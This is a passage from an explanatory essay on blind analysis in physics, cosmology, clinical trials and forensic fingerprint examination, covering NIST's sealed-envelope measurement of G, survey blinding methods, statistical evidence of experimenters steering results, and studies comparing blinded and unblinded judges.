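Schlamminger was due to open the envelope at an online meeting of the American Physical Society in April 2022. He had recorded his talk in advance and planned to read out the number live, but the video stopped before he could. NIST later said he realised at the last minute that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. Science News' *Centuries on, Newton's gravitational constant still can't be pinned down*, for which a reporter visited the laboratory a month after the cancelled talk, gives a slightly different order of events. Schlamminger had measured G for about three months, then made another run and got a different number. He didn't understand why, so he left the envelope closed. At that stage there were only hints that the quality of the vacuum was involved. A year later he still wasn't ready, and explained that "you can't unopen the envelope."

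The earlier account is more useful for judging the method because it shows what he could see. A secret error in the masses shifts every run by the same fraction, so disagreements between runs stay visible. He could find out that something was wrong without learning whether the wrong number was closer to the French one. The delay is also easier to trust because he didn't know the result. If he had, a sceptic could have suspected him of waiting for a number he preferred.

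*Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant using the BIPM Torsion Balance* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team found the cause during the year before July 2024. A small temperature difference across the vacuum chamber was pushing on the balance through the little gas left inside. Schlamminger told The Debrief, for *Sealed in an Envelope for a Decade*, that nobody had described the effect before and that BIPM had not allowed for it. He thought it unlikely to explain the whole difference between the laboratories, and the size of the effect at NIST supports his view. *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (Kumar, 2026) gives it as about 1.4 trillionths of a newton metre. That is roughly 45 parts per million of the gravitational twist from the copper masses, while the laboratories' results differ by about 250 parts per million. But little is known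 about the gas pressure and temperature in the French laboratory, so the effect could have been larger there.

#### What the envelope contained

Schlamminger opened the envelope on 11 July 2024, during a talk at a conference in Colorado. He knew his scrambled result, so he had worked out that the secret number would have to be fairly large and negative for his measurement to match BIPM's. It was, and he felt relieved. Later that day he realised that the number was too large, and that his value of G was well below BIPM's. He had wanted a particular answer, but blinding had kept him from steering his analysis towards it.

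The paper came out in *Metrologia* in April 2026. NIST gives the result as 6.67387 and says it is 0.0235% below the French one, but BIPM published the French result as 6.67554, which makes the difference 0.0250%. A gap of 0.0235% would require a French value of about 6.67544.

NIST's web page for *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) has an abstract that gives yet another result, 6.67366 ± 0.00020, which is 0.0281% below the BIPM value. This abstract is probably left over from an earlier draft. It states a relative uncertainty ten times smaller than its own figures imply, and its author list omits A. Possolo, whom NIST's announcement includes. Possolo had earlier worked with Schlamminger on statistical methods for combining conflicting values of G.

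Kumar reproduces the four separate results from the *Metrologia* paper:

| Heavy masses | Mode | G (10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²) | Stated uncertainty (parts per million) | Below BIPM's 6.67554 (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Servo | 6.673642 | 23 | 284 |
| Copper | Free | 6.674021 | 30 | 228 |
| Sapphire | Servo | 6.672637 | 38 | 435 |
| Sapphire | Free | 6.673636 | 94 | 285 |

All four results are below the French value, so the failure to reproduce it doesn't depend on how they are combined, although the final number does. A plain average is 6.67348, and weighting each result by its stated uncertainty gives 6.67356, ignoring the errors they share. NIST's published figure is higher than both averages because it came from a more complex Bayesian method, which allows for a separate error in each result.

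Some of the analysis therefore changed after the envelope was open. NIST describes two more years of extensive work between the talk and the paper. At the conference the team gave a preliminary uncertainty of 24.1 parts per million, while the abstract on the web page implies about 30. Nobody could have written that abstract's value of G before July 2024, so if it is a draft, the result later rose by about 31 parts per million, roughly one standard uncertainty, towards both the recommended value and the French one. The most likely reason is a change in the statistical method, which may have been justified. But a team can choose its rule for combining results while the masses are still secret.

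The remaining disagreement is harder to dismiss. NIST describes the copper and sapphire results as virtually identical, yet in the servo mode they differ by 151 parts per million, several times their stated uncertainties. Kumar calculates that the four results scatter almost three times as much as they should. He also finds that the free mode gives a stronger twist than the servo mode by nearly the same amount for copper and sapphire, although copper's gravitational pull is more than twice as strong. This points to a fixed error in one or both modes. Kumar does not claim to know the cause. His paper is a recent single-author preprint, and it treats the errors in the four comparisons as independent, which they probably are not. If such a fixed error exists, Abbott's secret number could not have removed it.

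Ian Robinson of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, who attended the conference but was not involved in the research, told Hunt that some very small and obscure effect had probably biased some of the measurements of G. Even so, the NIST result would be more informative than an unblinded one. Schlamminger had a number in mind and used the same apparatus that produced the French result, but his result fell on the opposite side of the recommended value. Because he could not see how close he was to the French result, readers can attribute the difference to the equipment or its surroundings with more confidence.

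### One sky, many teams

Cosmologists have fewer ways to blind their analyses than laboratory physicists do. They have only one universe to observe, and they can't ask a colleague to mislabel the masses in it, as they could in a laboratory experiment. Several teams often analyse the same survey for different purposes, so a hidden result that one team learns may unblind another. Cosmologists also know the preferred answers well. Anyone who measures how strongly matter clumps together, for example, knows what the radiation left over from the early universe predicts. Adding a secret number to the final answer does not work well, because analysts have to compare their data with a model at every stage, and those comparisons would show them which cosmological model the data favour.

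Blinding methods differ mainly in how early they alter the data. The Hyper Suprime-Cam survey, which used the Subaru telescope in Hawaii, measured tiny distortions in the shapes of distant galaxies. The gravity of matter between those galaxies and us bends their light, so stronger distortions mean clumpier matter. Analysts multiply the measured shapes by a calibration factor to correct measurement errors. The survey gave each team three copies of the galaxy catalogue, each with a different secret change to the calibration. In one copy, the change that would affect the results was zero, but nobody on the team knew which.

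The changes came in two layers. The first made the same copy look different to each team, so that teams couldn't compare catalogues. The head of a team could decrypt and remove this layer before the analysis began. Only one person outside the analysis could decrypt the second layer. Each team had to run its entire analysis three times and learned at the end which of the three results was real. This triples the computing, but analysts can make any plots they want.

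DESI, a survey that uses a telescope in Arizona to map millions of galaxies, blinds its analysis by altering the map itself. It measures each galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light, from which cosmologists calculate its distance. Galaxies are slightly more likely to lie about 500 million light years apart than somewhat closer or farther, and cosmologists use this preferred separation as a ruler to trace how the universe has expanded. For its first cosmological results, DESI converted redshifts to distances using one model of dark energy and back to redshifts using another, secret one, which made the ruler appear to be the wrong length. It also moved galaxies slightly, in a way that depended on how many neighbours they had, to disguise how fast matter was falling together, another quantity the survey measures.

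Because DESI changed the catalogue, everyone who used it was blinded without having to do anything. The method protects people from accidentally steering an analysis toward the result they expect, but the true redshifts were still on the collaboration's computers, so it would not have stopped anyone determined to look.

The Dark Energy Survey, which observed from Chile, also blinded at a later stage. Its analysts boil down the positions and shapes of many millions of galaxies to a list of several hundred numbers, which they call the data vector. A program then computes what theory predicts for this list in a reference universe and in a secret one, and adds the difference to the measurements:

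altered data = measured data + (prediction for secret universe − prediction for reference universe)

Suppose one entry in the list is 10.2, and theory predicts 10.0 in the reference universe and 10.5 in the secret one. The analyst sees 10.7, which is the real entry plus the difference between the two predictions. All the entries shift together, as they would if the universe were slightly different. This approximately preserves how well theory fits the data, so the analysts can still test whether the data make sense. The approximation gets worse the more the secret universe differs from the reference one. Random offsets for each entry would have produced a list that no universe could match, and the analysts could not have told a fault in the data from the effects of blinding.

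#### Permission to look

Before unblinding, cosmologists must show that their analysis passes tests that do not reveal the answer. They check that quantities that should be zero are zero, that the pipeline recovers the right answer from simulated surveys, and that the results barely change when they leave out part of the data or use another method for estimating distances. The Dark Energy Survey also let its analysts compare results on graphs without numbers on the axes, so they could see whether two versions of an analysis agreed without seeing the values. For its analysis of three years of data, the survey required the best-fitting model to describe the measurements acceptably, with the limit set in advance at a probability of 1%.

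Such tests follow Oser's advice to list every check in advance, and they give reviewers something definite to approve. In the NIST experiment, the data had to be consistent with each other, and Schlamminger, who had the most at stake, decided when they were. He was evidently strict, since he called off one unblinding in public. With a review committee like BABAR's, the experiment would not have had to rely on his strictness.

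### What can go wrong behind the curtain

A closed box can hide an unexpected background as well as a signal, because analysts estimate the background inside the box from the data outside it and may miss a fault that produces events only inside. Salting reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. When the LUX team removed the fake events from its data in 2016, a few odd events remained that were not plausible dark matter. In some of them, a single sensor had collected most of the light. The team designed new cuts to remove such events, checked that they would discard almost no real signals, and said in its paper that it had added the cuts after unblinding.

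When the signal itself needs close study, Roodman suggests developing the method on a small part of the data and then applying it unchanged to the rest. He thinks there is no correct size for that part, because a sample that is too small will miss rare backgrounds and one that is too large will show the analysts most of the answer in advance. A team that hides its signal region in a box can also open the areas next to the box first, and stop if the number of events there differs from its estimate.

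The strict rule against any change after unblinding could force a team to publish an analysis it knows to be flawed, but few collaborations follow it when they find a real fault. The Dark Energy Survey divided the main galaxy sample for its three-year results into six groups by distance. When it unblinded the results, no model the team considered fit all six groups well. The team dropped the two most distant groups and stated in its publications that it had done so after unblinding.

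A reader may reasonably trust a result less if the team changed its analysis after unblinding. Reasonable rules would require the team to also publish the result from its original plan, justify the change without referring to the answer, and get approval from someone other than the analyst. Even then, the revised analysis would not be blind. The Dark Energy Survey changed its analysis because of a poor fit, which is a better reason than an unwelcome value, but by then the analysts could see both.

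In *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, Golub (2023) doubts that physicists need the practice at all. Of his complaints, these experiments can best answer the one that blinding hinders the search for errors that emerge only during a measurement. NIST's gas effect was such an error. It was new to the literature and came to light because two blind runs disagreed, and the team tracked it down without knowing the value of G. The sealed envelope may even have helped, because Schlamminger could not reassure himself that one of the two runs was close to the French value.

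Golub's argument is stronger where blinding removes a tool that analysts need, as KTeV's sign flip did when the team had to estimate its errors. Blinding also takes time. Klein and Roodman say that in their examples it slowed the work only to the extent that people checked more carefully before they looked, but they chose examples of successful blind analyses. A survey team that runs everything three times, or a collaboration that spends six months on a fake merger, loses more time than that.

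## What the record of published measurements shows

Whether blinding is worth the time depends partly on how much experimenters' expectations shaped unblinded results. Past measurements can help answer this, because physicists now know many quantities far better than the people who first measured them. If experimenters steered their results towards an accepted value, those results should agree too closely and, where that value was wrong, err in the same direction.

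### The electron's charge and the speed of light

The best-known example is the charge of the electron. Millikan's value, 4.774 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units, was about 0.6% too low because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. In a 1974 speech at Caltech, the physicist Richard Feynman said that each later value was a little higher than the last. He thought physicists looked for a reason to reject a number well above Millikan's, and looked less hard when their number was close to his.

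This describes asymmetric scrutiny well, but it is doubtful as history. The physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 4.770 for the electron's charge in 1929, slightly below Millikan's, and 4.8025 in 1941, almost the modern figure. Most of the rise came when physicists began to calculate the charge from X-ray measurements of crystals, which do not depend on the viscosity of air. Physicists may have trusted the old value for too long, but the rise looks more like a sudden change than a gradual one.

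Measurements of the speed of light provide stronger evidence. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) lists the main results from 1935 to 1950. The modern value is 299,792.458 km/s.

| Year and method | Result (km/s) | Stated error | Distance from modern value, in stated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935, rotating mirror | 299,774 | 6 | 3.1 low |
| 1937, modulated light | 299,771 | 15 | 1.4 low |
| 1940, modulated light | 299,771 | 10 | 2.1 low |
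| 1941, modulated light | 299,776 | 14 | 1.2 low |
| 1947, resonating cylinder | 299,793 | 9 | 0.1 high |
| 1949, modulated light | 299,796 | 2 | 1.8 high |
| 1949, radar | 299,792.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| 1950, modulated light | 299,792.7 | 0.25 | 1.0 high |

In 1957, Birge counted eight results from the low period, by six investigators using four methods. The results agreed about twice as well as their stated errors implied. He could not see why different methods should all have errors of similar size in the same direction. His explanation was that an investigator with a delicate new apparatus starts with numbers far from the accepted value, hunts for faults "until he gets a result close to the accepted value", and then stops.

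Birge had helped create the problem by recommending 299,776 ± 4 as early as 1934 and by understating the error on the 1935 result. He had sorted its nearly 3,000 observations into good and bad, and calculated the error from the spread of the good ones alone. If he had used them all, the error would have been 13.3, and the result would have been within one and a half errors of the modern value. The understated error can therefore account for much of the first miss, but it doesn't explain why the next few results were about the same.

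Some of the people who exposed the mistake were trying to measure distances, not the speed of light. During the Second World War, British engineers who guided bombers by radar found that the official value gave systematically wrong distances. Carl Aslakson had the same trouble when he adapted an American radar system for surveying. He checked his equipment and calculations, and as a last resort worked backwards to the speed that would make the radar distances match ground surveys. Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service analysed the discrepancy independently and got 299,792.3 km/s. Both needed accurate distances, which agreeing with Birge's value would not have given them.

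Measurements of some constants show the opposite pattern. In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, Youden complained that two laboratories almost always differed by a large multiple of their stated errors, as laboratories measuring G still do. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined measured and recommended values of the fundamental constants and found that reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors. Steering could produce that, because results that agree make everyone too confident. But so could failing to think of everything that might be wrong with an apparatus, and Henrion and Fischhoff compare their finding with the overconfidence psychologists observe in other judgments.

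### Values that move in small steps

The Particle Data Group, an international team that compiles results in particle physics, plots how its listed values for a few particle properties have changed from edition to edition (*History plots*, 2024). Physicists often cite such plots as signs of steering, because some values changed a lot through the small steps that Barlow noted.

Small steps are weak evidence, however, because each new average includes most of the old data. If new measurements reduce the error on an average from σ₁ to σ₂, an honest change in the average has a standard deviation of

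√(σ₁² − σ₂²)

which is always smaller than σ₁. When the error shrinks by a tenth, the typical step is only 0.44 of the old error, and a step larger than the whole of the old error happens about 2% of the time. A long run of steps in the same direction is harder to explain, since honest steps should go up as often as down.

The compilers' own choices also affect the plots. According to the Particle Data Group's *Introduction* (2018) to its review, they may leave out a measurement that is clearly inconsistent with others that seem more reliable, by a criterion that is sometimes "quite subjective". They acknowledged the danger in the 2004 edition, as quoted by Science 2.0, writing that it is "not infrequent" for the main body of data to be wrong and the outlying result right.

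### Fourteen B-meson lifetimes

B mesons come in charged and neutral forms with slightly different lifetimes. Roodman collected 14 measurements of the ratio between the two lifetimes. The average was 1.073.

Chi-squared is the sum of the squared distances from the average, with each distance measured in units of the result's stated error. For example, one measurement by SLD, an experiment in California, gave 1.037, with a random error of 0.025 and a systematic error of 0.024. Squaring the two errors, adding them and taking the square root gives a combined error of 0.035. The result is 0.036 below the average, which is 1.04 times the combined error, so it adds the square of 1.04, or 1.08, to chi-squared. The table shows the same calculation for all 14 results. Where a result has different errors above and below, the calculation uses the error on the side facing the average.

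| Experiment and data | Ratio | Combined error | Distance from average, in errors | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, 1999–2001 | 1.091 | 0.027 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| BABAR, 1999–2001 | 1.082 | 0.029 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| SLD, 1993–98 | 1.037 | 0.035 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| SLD, 1993–95 | 1.03 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| OPAL, 1991–93 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| OPAL, 1993–95 | 1.079 | 0.076 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
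| L3, 1994–95 | 1.09 | 0.076 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| DELPHI, 1994–95 | 1.045 | 0.031 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| DELPHI, 1991–93 (first method) | 1.06 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| DELPHI, 1991–93 (second method) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| CDF, 1992–95 (first method) | 1.110 | 0.064 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| CDF, 1992–95 (second method) | 1.093 | 0.072 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| ALEPH, 1991–94 | 1.27 | 0.19 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| ALEPH, 1991–95 | 1.085 | 0.062 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

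The last column adds up to 4.5, apart from rounding. If the stated errors are right, each of the 14 results should contribute about 1. The expected total is 13 because the average is calculated from the same results and so lies a little closer to them than the true value does. Physicists say that the set has 13 degrees of freedom.

Chance alone makes the total vary by about 5 either way, but it can't go below zero, so low totals are rarer than that spread suggests. The probability of a total of 4.5 or less is

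(1 / 26,056) × ∫₀^4.5 x^5.5 e^(−x/2) dx = 0.015

where the constant makes the probabilities of all possible totals add up to 1. Honest results with correct errors would agree this closely about 1.5% of the time, or in one set out of 65. The worst of 14 honest results typically misses by about two errors, but here the worst misses by 1.04.

The four speed-of-light results from 1935 to 1941 look just as suspicious. Their chi-squared is 0.13, where about 3 would be normal. Independent results would agree this closely by chance about 1% of the time, although two of these came from the same physicist.

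Steering is only one possible explanation for how closely the B meson results agree. Cautious teams may also have overstated their errors. The errors would have to be overstated by 70% for 4.5 to be the expected total, but an overstatement of only 14% raises the probability of a total that low from 1.5% to 5%. Some of the experiments also probably relied on the same assumptions about how B mesons decay. A mistake in a shared assumption would shift all of their results together, so allowing for it increases the stated errors but not the spread.

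Roodman also chose this set as an illustration, and some sets will agree this well by luck among the more than 40,000 measurements the Particle Data Group had listed by 2018. He calls the agreement suspicious but draws no negative conclusion about any single result. If the teams did steer their results, they moved them towards the correct value, because later and much more precise measurements give a ratio of about 1.076.

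When measurements of a quantity scatter more widely than their stated errors predict, the Particle Data Group enlarges the error on their average, but it doesn't change the error when they agree more closely than predicted.

### Cosmological parameters

Croft and Dailey (2011), in *On the measurement of cosmological parameters*, searched the abstracts of papers published from 1990 to 2010 and collected 637 measurements of 12 cosmological quantities, such as the density of matter and the expansion rate of the universe. They compared each measurement with a reference value, usually from the WMAP satellite, which mapped the radiation left over from the early universe.

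Overall, cosmologists had been overconfident. About a fifth of the measurements differed from the reference value by more than twice their stated error, when only 5% should have. But of the 28 measurements of dark energy density published since 2003, only two differed from it by more than their stated error, when about nine should have. If the 28 were independent and their stated errors correct, two or fewer would differ by that much about once in 450 tries.

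The chi-squared for the same 28 results is an unremarkable 22.7, but 16 of that comes from one result that lies 4 error bars from the reference value. Croft and Dailey point out that the other 27 contribute an average of only 0.26 each, but blinding is meant to prevent steps like removing an awkward outlier before testing whether results agree too well. The count of misses is better evidence because a single outlier cannot change it much.

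Croft and Dailey also calculate the average distance of measurements from the reference value, in units of the stated error. If errors are normally distributed, this average should be about 0.80, not 1 as they say. This makes some of their low averages less suspicious. For example, the average for recent supernova measurements, with systematic errors left out, is 0.77 ± 0.12, about what honest results would give.

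Overstated errors could account for the dark-energy results. If cosmologists had stated errors 50% larger than necessary, two or fewer misses out of 28 would happen about a quarter of the time. Shared data could also account for the results, because the 28 measurements came from only about 11 groups, and some used the same observations or built WMAP's results into their assumptions. If they were equivalent to only 11 independent measurements, with one miss among them, the probability of so few misses would be about 9%. *How many cosmological parameters?* similarly argues that separate analyses of WMAP's first and second years of data would tend to give the same values, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent datasets.

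Selective publication is harder to judge. A team with an odd value might not publish it, or might leave it out of the abstract. Croft and Dailey estimate that their search missed about 40% of the available measurements. But a team that measures several quantities may draw attention to the most surprising one, which would put too many outliers into abstracts. Some odd values were still published. *Median statistics cosmological parameter values* (2013), which reanalyses 582 of the measurements, includes a matter density of 39, more than 100 times the accepted figure.

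Measurements of σ₈, a measure of how strongly matter clumps together, are more suggestive. Before WMAP's first results in 2003, values from galaxy clusters fell on both sides of the later reference value of 0.816, while those from gravitational lensing tended to be nearer 1. Afterwards, cluster values below about 0.8 stopped appearing and lensing values no longer tended towards 1. Researchers may have started checking their results until they agreed with WMAP. They may also have included WMAP's data in their calculations, which is legitimate if they say so. Croft and Dailey think this explains much of the change. They present their findings as a warning and suggest that cosmologists use blind analysis more.

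### Comparing fields before and after blinding

A better test would compare results in the same field before and after it adopted blinding. Researchers would need to know which measurements were blind and how many analyses changed after unblinding. They would also need a later, much more precise value to compare the results with, and similar fields that never adopted blinding as controls, because detectors and statistical methods improve anyway. If blinding stops analysts from steering their results, chi-squared should rise to its expected level in the fields that adopted it and change less in the others.

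Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that, before blinding was introduced, every team with an outlying result redid its work once, as in the earlier worked example. Having an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% threshold would then take roughly 70 independent results from each period. Roodman's set had 14. Neither he nor Croft and Dailey compared results from before and after blinding. Croft and Dailey sorted their measurements by quantity, technique, year and journal, but not by whether the analysts were blind.

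### Blind and wrong

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos, particles that pass almost freely through rock, had apparently travelled faster than light from CERN to a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, about 730 kilometres away. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes a blind analysis of some 16,000 neutrinos. The collaboration deliberately used timing settings from 2006, which lacked several important calibrations, so the neutrinos appeared to arrive an unrealistic 1,048.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. After calibrating the whole timing system and the distance, it applied corrections of −987.8 nanoseconds, which left the neutrinos 60.7 nanoseconds early, six times the combined error.

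This was weaker blinding than a random secret number, because anyone who knew the new calibrations could have added them up. But the mistake came from a badly connected fibre-optic cable, not from steering. The cable carried the time signal to the detector and delayed it by 73 nanoseconds, while the team had allowed only 1 nanosecond of uncertainty for the fibres. A badly calibrated clock partly cancelled the delay. When the team corrected both faults, the same neutrinos were measured as arriving 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a random error of 7.4 nanoseconds.

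OPERA's internal checks could not have found a constant delay. The physicists compared day with night, summer with spring and autumn, and low energies with high ones, but the loose cable affected both sides of every comparison equally. They also repeated the measurement with shorter neutrino pulses, but *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) explains that the cable was still loose, so the repeat contained the same error.

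Other detectors in the same laboratory provided better checks. *Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012) describes how physicists compared the times at which OPERA and a neighbouring detector, LVD, recorded muons. The two detectors' timings differed by about 73 nanoseconds from mid-2008 to the end of 2011. Measurements of seven neutrinos from CERN at a third detector, ICARUS, showed them travelling at the speed of light. OPERA's own result matched this in 2012, when a dedicated run with improved timing gave a difference of 0.6 nanoseconds from light's travel time, well within the error, according to *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (2012).

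The value OPERA measured had given physicists a reason to keep looking for errors. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987, though of much lower energy, had matched the speed of light more than 10,000 times as closely as OPERA's seemed to. Adam and colleagues declined to interpret their result and said they would keep searching for unknown errors. If a loose cable had shifted the result by only 5 nanoseconds, it might never have been noticed. Blinding stops analysts from steering a result, but it doesn't remove systematic errors or make people search as hard for a fault behind a plausible number as behind an absurd one.

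A disagreement over the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force, has been harder to settle. In 2022 the CDF collaboration at Fermilab reported 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV, far above the theoretical prediction of about 80,357. CDF's physicists had blinded their analysis with a hidden offset of up to 50 MeV in either direction. In 2024 CMS reported 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV, in line with the prediction. If the errors are independent, the two measurements differ by more than five times their combined error, so at least one probably contains a systematic error that its team underestimated.

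CDF's offset also came from a rather narrow range for a result so far from the prediction. If every offset in the range was equally likely, there was about a three-in-four chance that the displayed value would be more than 50 MeV above the prediction. In that case, the team could have told that the true result was above it too, though not by how much. A wider range would have hidden the direction as well.

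## Experiments that compare judges who know the wanted answer with judges who do not

Medical researchers can estimate how knowing the treatment affects a judgment by asking two people to judge the same patient and telling only one of them which treatment the patient received. Old measurements don't allow this comparison, because they cannot show what an experimenter would have reported without knowing the accepted value.

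### Two assessors for the same patient

Suppose a trial compares a new wound dressing with an old one. A nurse who knows which patients got the new dressing records whether each wound has healed, and a second assessor, who doesn't know, judges the same wounds from photographs. The trial then gives two estimates of the benefit. Between 2012 and 2014, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson, who studies trial methods at Odense University Hospital in Denmark, and his colleagues published three reviews of trials that had used both kinds of assessor, covering 51 trials in all.

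One review dealt with yes-or-no outcomes, for which researchers usually state the benefit as an odds ratio. This is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a number below 1 means the treatment helps. On average, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96, according to Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*. If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, which is a modest benefit, unblinded ones would typically report

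0.80 × 0.64 = 0.51

and the treatment would seem to halve the odds of a bad outcome. A useless treatment would seem to cut them by 36%.

For outcomes on a scale, such as a depression score, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40). *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* puts the exaggeration at between 27% and 68%, depending on the type of outcome. The 27% matches the review of how long patients went before some event, and the 68% is for scales. The 68% can't be compared directly with the 36%, because it is a share of the benefit that blinded assessors found, which must have been about 0.34 standard deviations. By the usual conversion, the odds ratio of 0.64 behind the 36% corresponds to 0.25 standard deviations, so the bias was about the same size in both reviews.

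Comparing blinded and unblinded assessors within one trial is a strong design because both judge the same patients, so nothing about the patients can explain a gap between their estimates of the treatment's benefit. A difference in strictness mostly cancels out, because a strict assessor is strict with both treatment groups, but a difference in accuracy does not. A blinded assessor who works from photographs may make more random mistakes than an unblinded assessor in the room, and random mistakes make a real benefit look smaller. Some of the gap may therefore come from the blinded assessor's poorer information rather than the unblinded assessor's hopes. Trials in which both assessors watch the same recording avoid this problem.

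Hróbjartsson and colleagues also reviewed 12 trials that had randomly assigned patients to a blinded or an unblinded part. In trials of complementary medicine where patients reported their own symptoms, lack of blinding exaggerated the benefit by 0.56 standard deviations, more than twice the figure for assessors. This exaggeration is not necessarily all misreporting, because patients who know about the treatment may really feel better.

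### Comparing whole trials

Few trials use two sets of assessors. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) instead compared trials that blinded people with trials that did not. Their project, MetaBLIND, started from the systematic reviews that Cochrane, an international network of medical researchers, published or updated in one year. These reviews contain meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials of similar treatments. The team kept 142 meta-analyses that included both blinded and unblinded trials, 1,153 trials in all. Within each meta-analysis, they divided the odds ratio from the unblinded trials by the odds ratio from the blinded trials, then averaged these ratios across meta-analyses.

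| People not blinded | Who determined the outcome | Trials | Unblinded odds ratio ÷ blinded odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | The patients | 132 | 0.91 (0.61–1.34) |
| Patients | Blinded observers | 95 | 0.98 (0.69–1.39) |
| Doctors and nurses | Doctors and nurses, through decisions such as readmission | 173 | 1.01 (0.84–1.19) |
| Doctors and nurses | Blinded observers or patients | 91 | 0.97 (0.64–1.45) |
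| Outcome assessors | The assessors, using some judgment | 397 | 1.01 (0.86–1.18) |

A figure below 1 would mean that unblinded trials exaggerate the benefit. None of the five is clearly below 1, and the one for outcome assessors is almost exactly 1. The estimates rose slightly with subjectivity, from 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes to 1.10 for the most, whereas bias that grows with subjectivity should make them fall. The intervals around these estimates were wide.

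Hróbjartsson, who had found the 36%, was one of the two people who conceived and organised MetaBLIND, whose result seems to contradict that figure. The team planned its main analyses in advance, and the two people who scored the subjectivity of each outcome did so without seeing the trials' results. Moustgaard and colleagues say they did not expect this result, and they give many reasons why it might be wrong. Researchers tend to look for reasons to doubt unwelcome results, but the reasons given here are good.

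### How both findings can be true

The estimates of 36% and zero exaggeration conflict less than they appear to, because their intervals overlap. The interval from the reviews of paired assessors runs from 0.43 to 0.96, and MetaBLIND's runs from 0.86 to 1.18. A true average between 0.86 and 0.96, which means an exaggeration of 4% to 14%, would fit both.

The averages also cover different trials. Researchers who pay for a second set of assessors probably suspect that the first set could be biased, so the 51 trials may come from the settings where knowledge does most harm. Suppose unblinded assessors exaggerate by 36% in a quarter of trials with subjective outcomes and not at all in the rest. The average ratio would then be

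0.64^0.25 = 0.89

which MetaBLIND could not have told apart from 1.

Comparing different trials can hide exaggeration by unblinded assessors. Trials that imitate everyday practice, with few restrictions on who takes part, may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits, which would offset the exaggeration. Some "blinded" assessors may have worked out which patients got the drug, and the MetaBLIND team may have misclassified some trials because it often had to infer who was blinded from phrases such as "double blind". Both kinds of mistake make the two groups of trials look more alike. The sample also left out fields in which everybody blinds because they consider it essential.

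Other weaknesses in unblinded trials cannot explain the null result so easily. Trials with blinded assessors were more likely to hide which treatment the next patient would get, and poor concealment usually makes treatments look better. This difference in concealment should have made the unblinded trials look more biased than they were. When the team adjusted for it, the result barely changed.

Comparisons between trials have also given varied results. Page and colleagues found that trials without double blinding exaggerated odds ratios by 8% overall, though the interval included no exaggeration, and by 23% when outcomes were subjective. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) later pooled a larger set, including 1,579 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, and concluded that trials without blinded assessors may overestimate benefits. It rated the certainty of that evidence as low and that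 of the evidence from paired assessors as moderate.

The comparisons between paired assessors are better evidence than MetaBLIND that knowing the treatment can change a judgment, but MetaBLIND tells us more about published trials as a whole. The average exaggeration across all trials with subjective outcomes is probably well below 36%, but nobody can yet reliably identify the trials with large errors. Moustgaard and colleagues recommend keeping blinding wherever it is feasible, which is sensible because a second look at a photograph takes little effort.

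### Fingerprint examiners and their own earlier decisions

Expectations can come from hope for a new treatment, but also from information about a case. A fingerprint examiner, for example, may know that the police have a suspect or that someone else has already reached a conclusion. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an innocent American, and several other examiners confirmed the match.

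Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used the FBI's mistaken fingerprint match to test five examiners, who had an average of 17 years' experience. Each examiner had agreed to be tested at some unknown time within a year. A colleague then handed over a pair of prints, said it was the pair the FBI had got wrong, and asked for an opinion based on the prints alone. The pair was actually one that the same examiner had declared a definite match about five years earlier.

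Only one of the five examiners called their pair a match again. Three said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was not enough information to decide. Two other experienced examiners, who had heard no story about the prints, had judged all five pairs to be matches.

Because the experiment tested only five examiners, the share of examiners whom such a story would sway could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. It also had no control group of examiners who rechecked their old cases without a misleading story, so it cannot show how many would have changed their minds anyway. The two outside examiners partly make up for this. The story was also unusually strong, because nobody wants to repeat a famous mistake. In earlier laboratory work by the same group, emotional stories influenced students only when the prints were unclear.

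Dror and Charlton ran a second experiment with more ordinary information. They gave six examiners eight pairs each from their own past cases, and for half the pairs they added a detail such as a suspect's confession. The examiners changed 4 of the 24 decisions with an added detail and 2 of the 24 without one. Experienced examiners evidently sometimes reverse their own decisions for no special reason, and the difference between four and two could easily be due to chance. The two experiments show that a strong story can overturn an expert's judgment, but they provide little evidence of how often routine case information does.

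Dror and other forensic researchers later proposed a rule called linear sequential unmasking, which controls the order in which an examiner receives information.

1. The examiner studies the mark from the crime scene alone and writes down its features and how clear they are.
2. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's print and compare the two.
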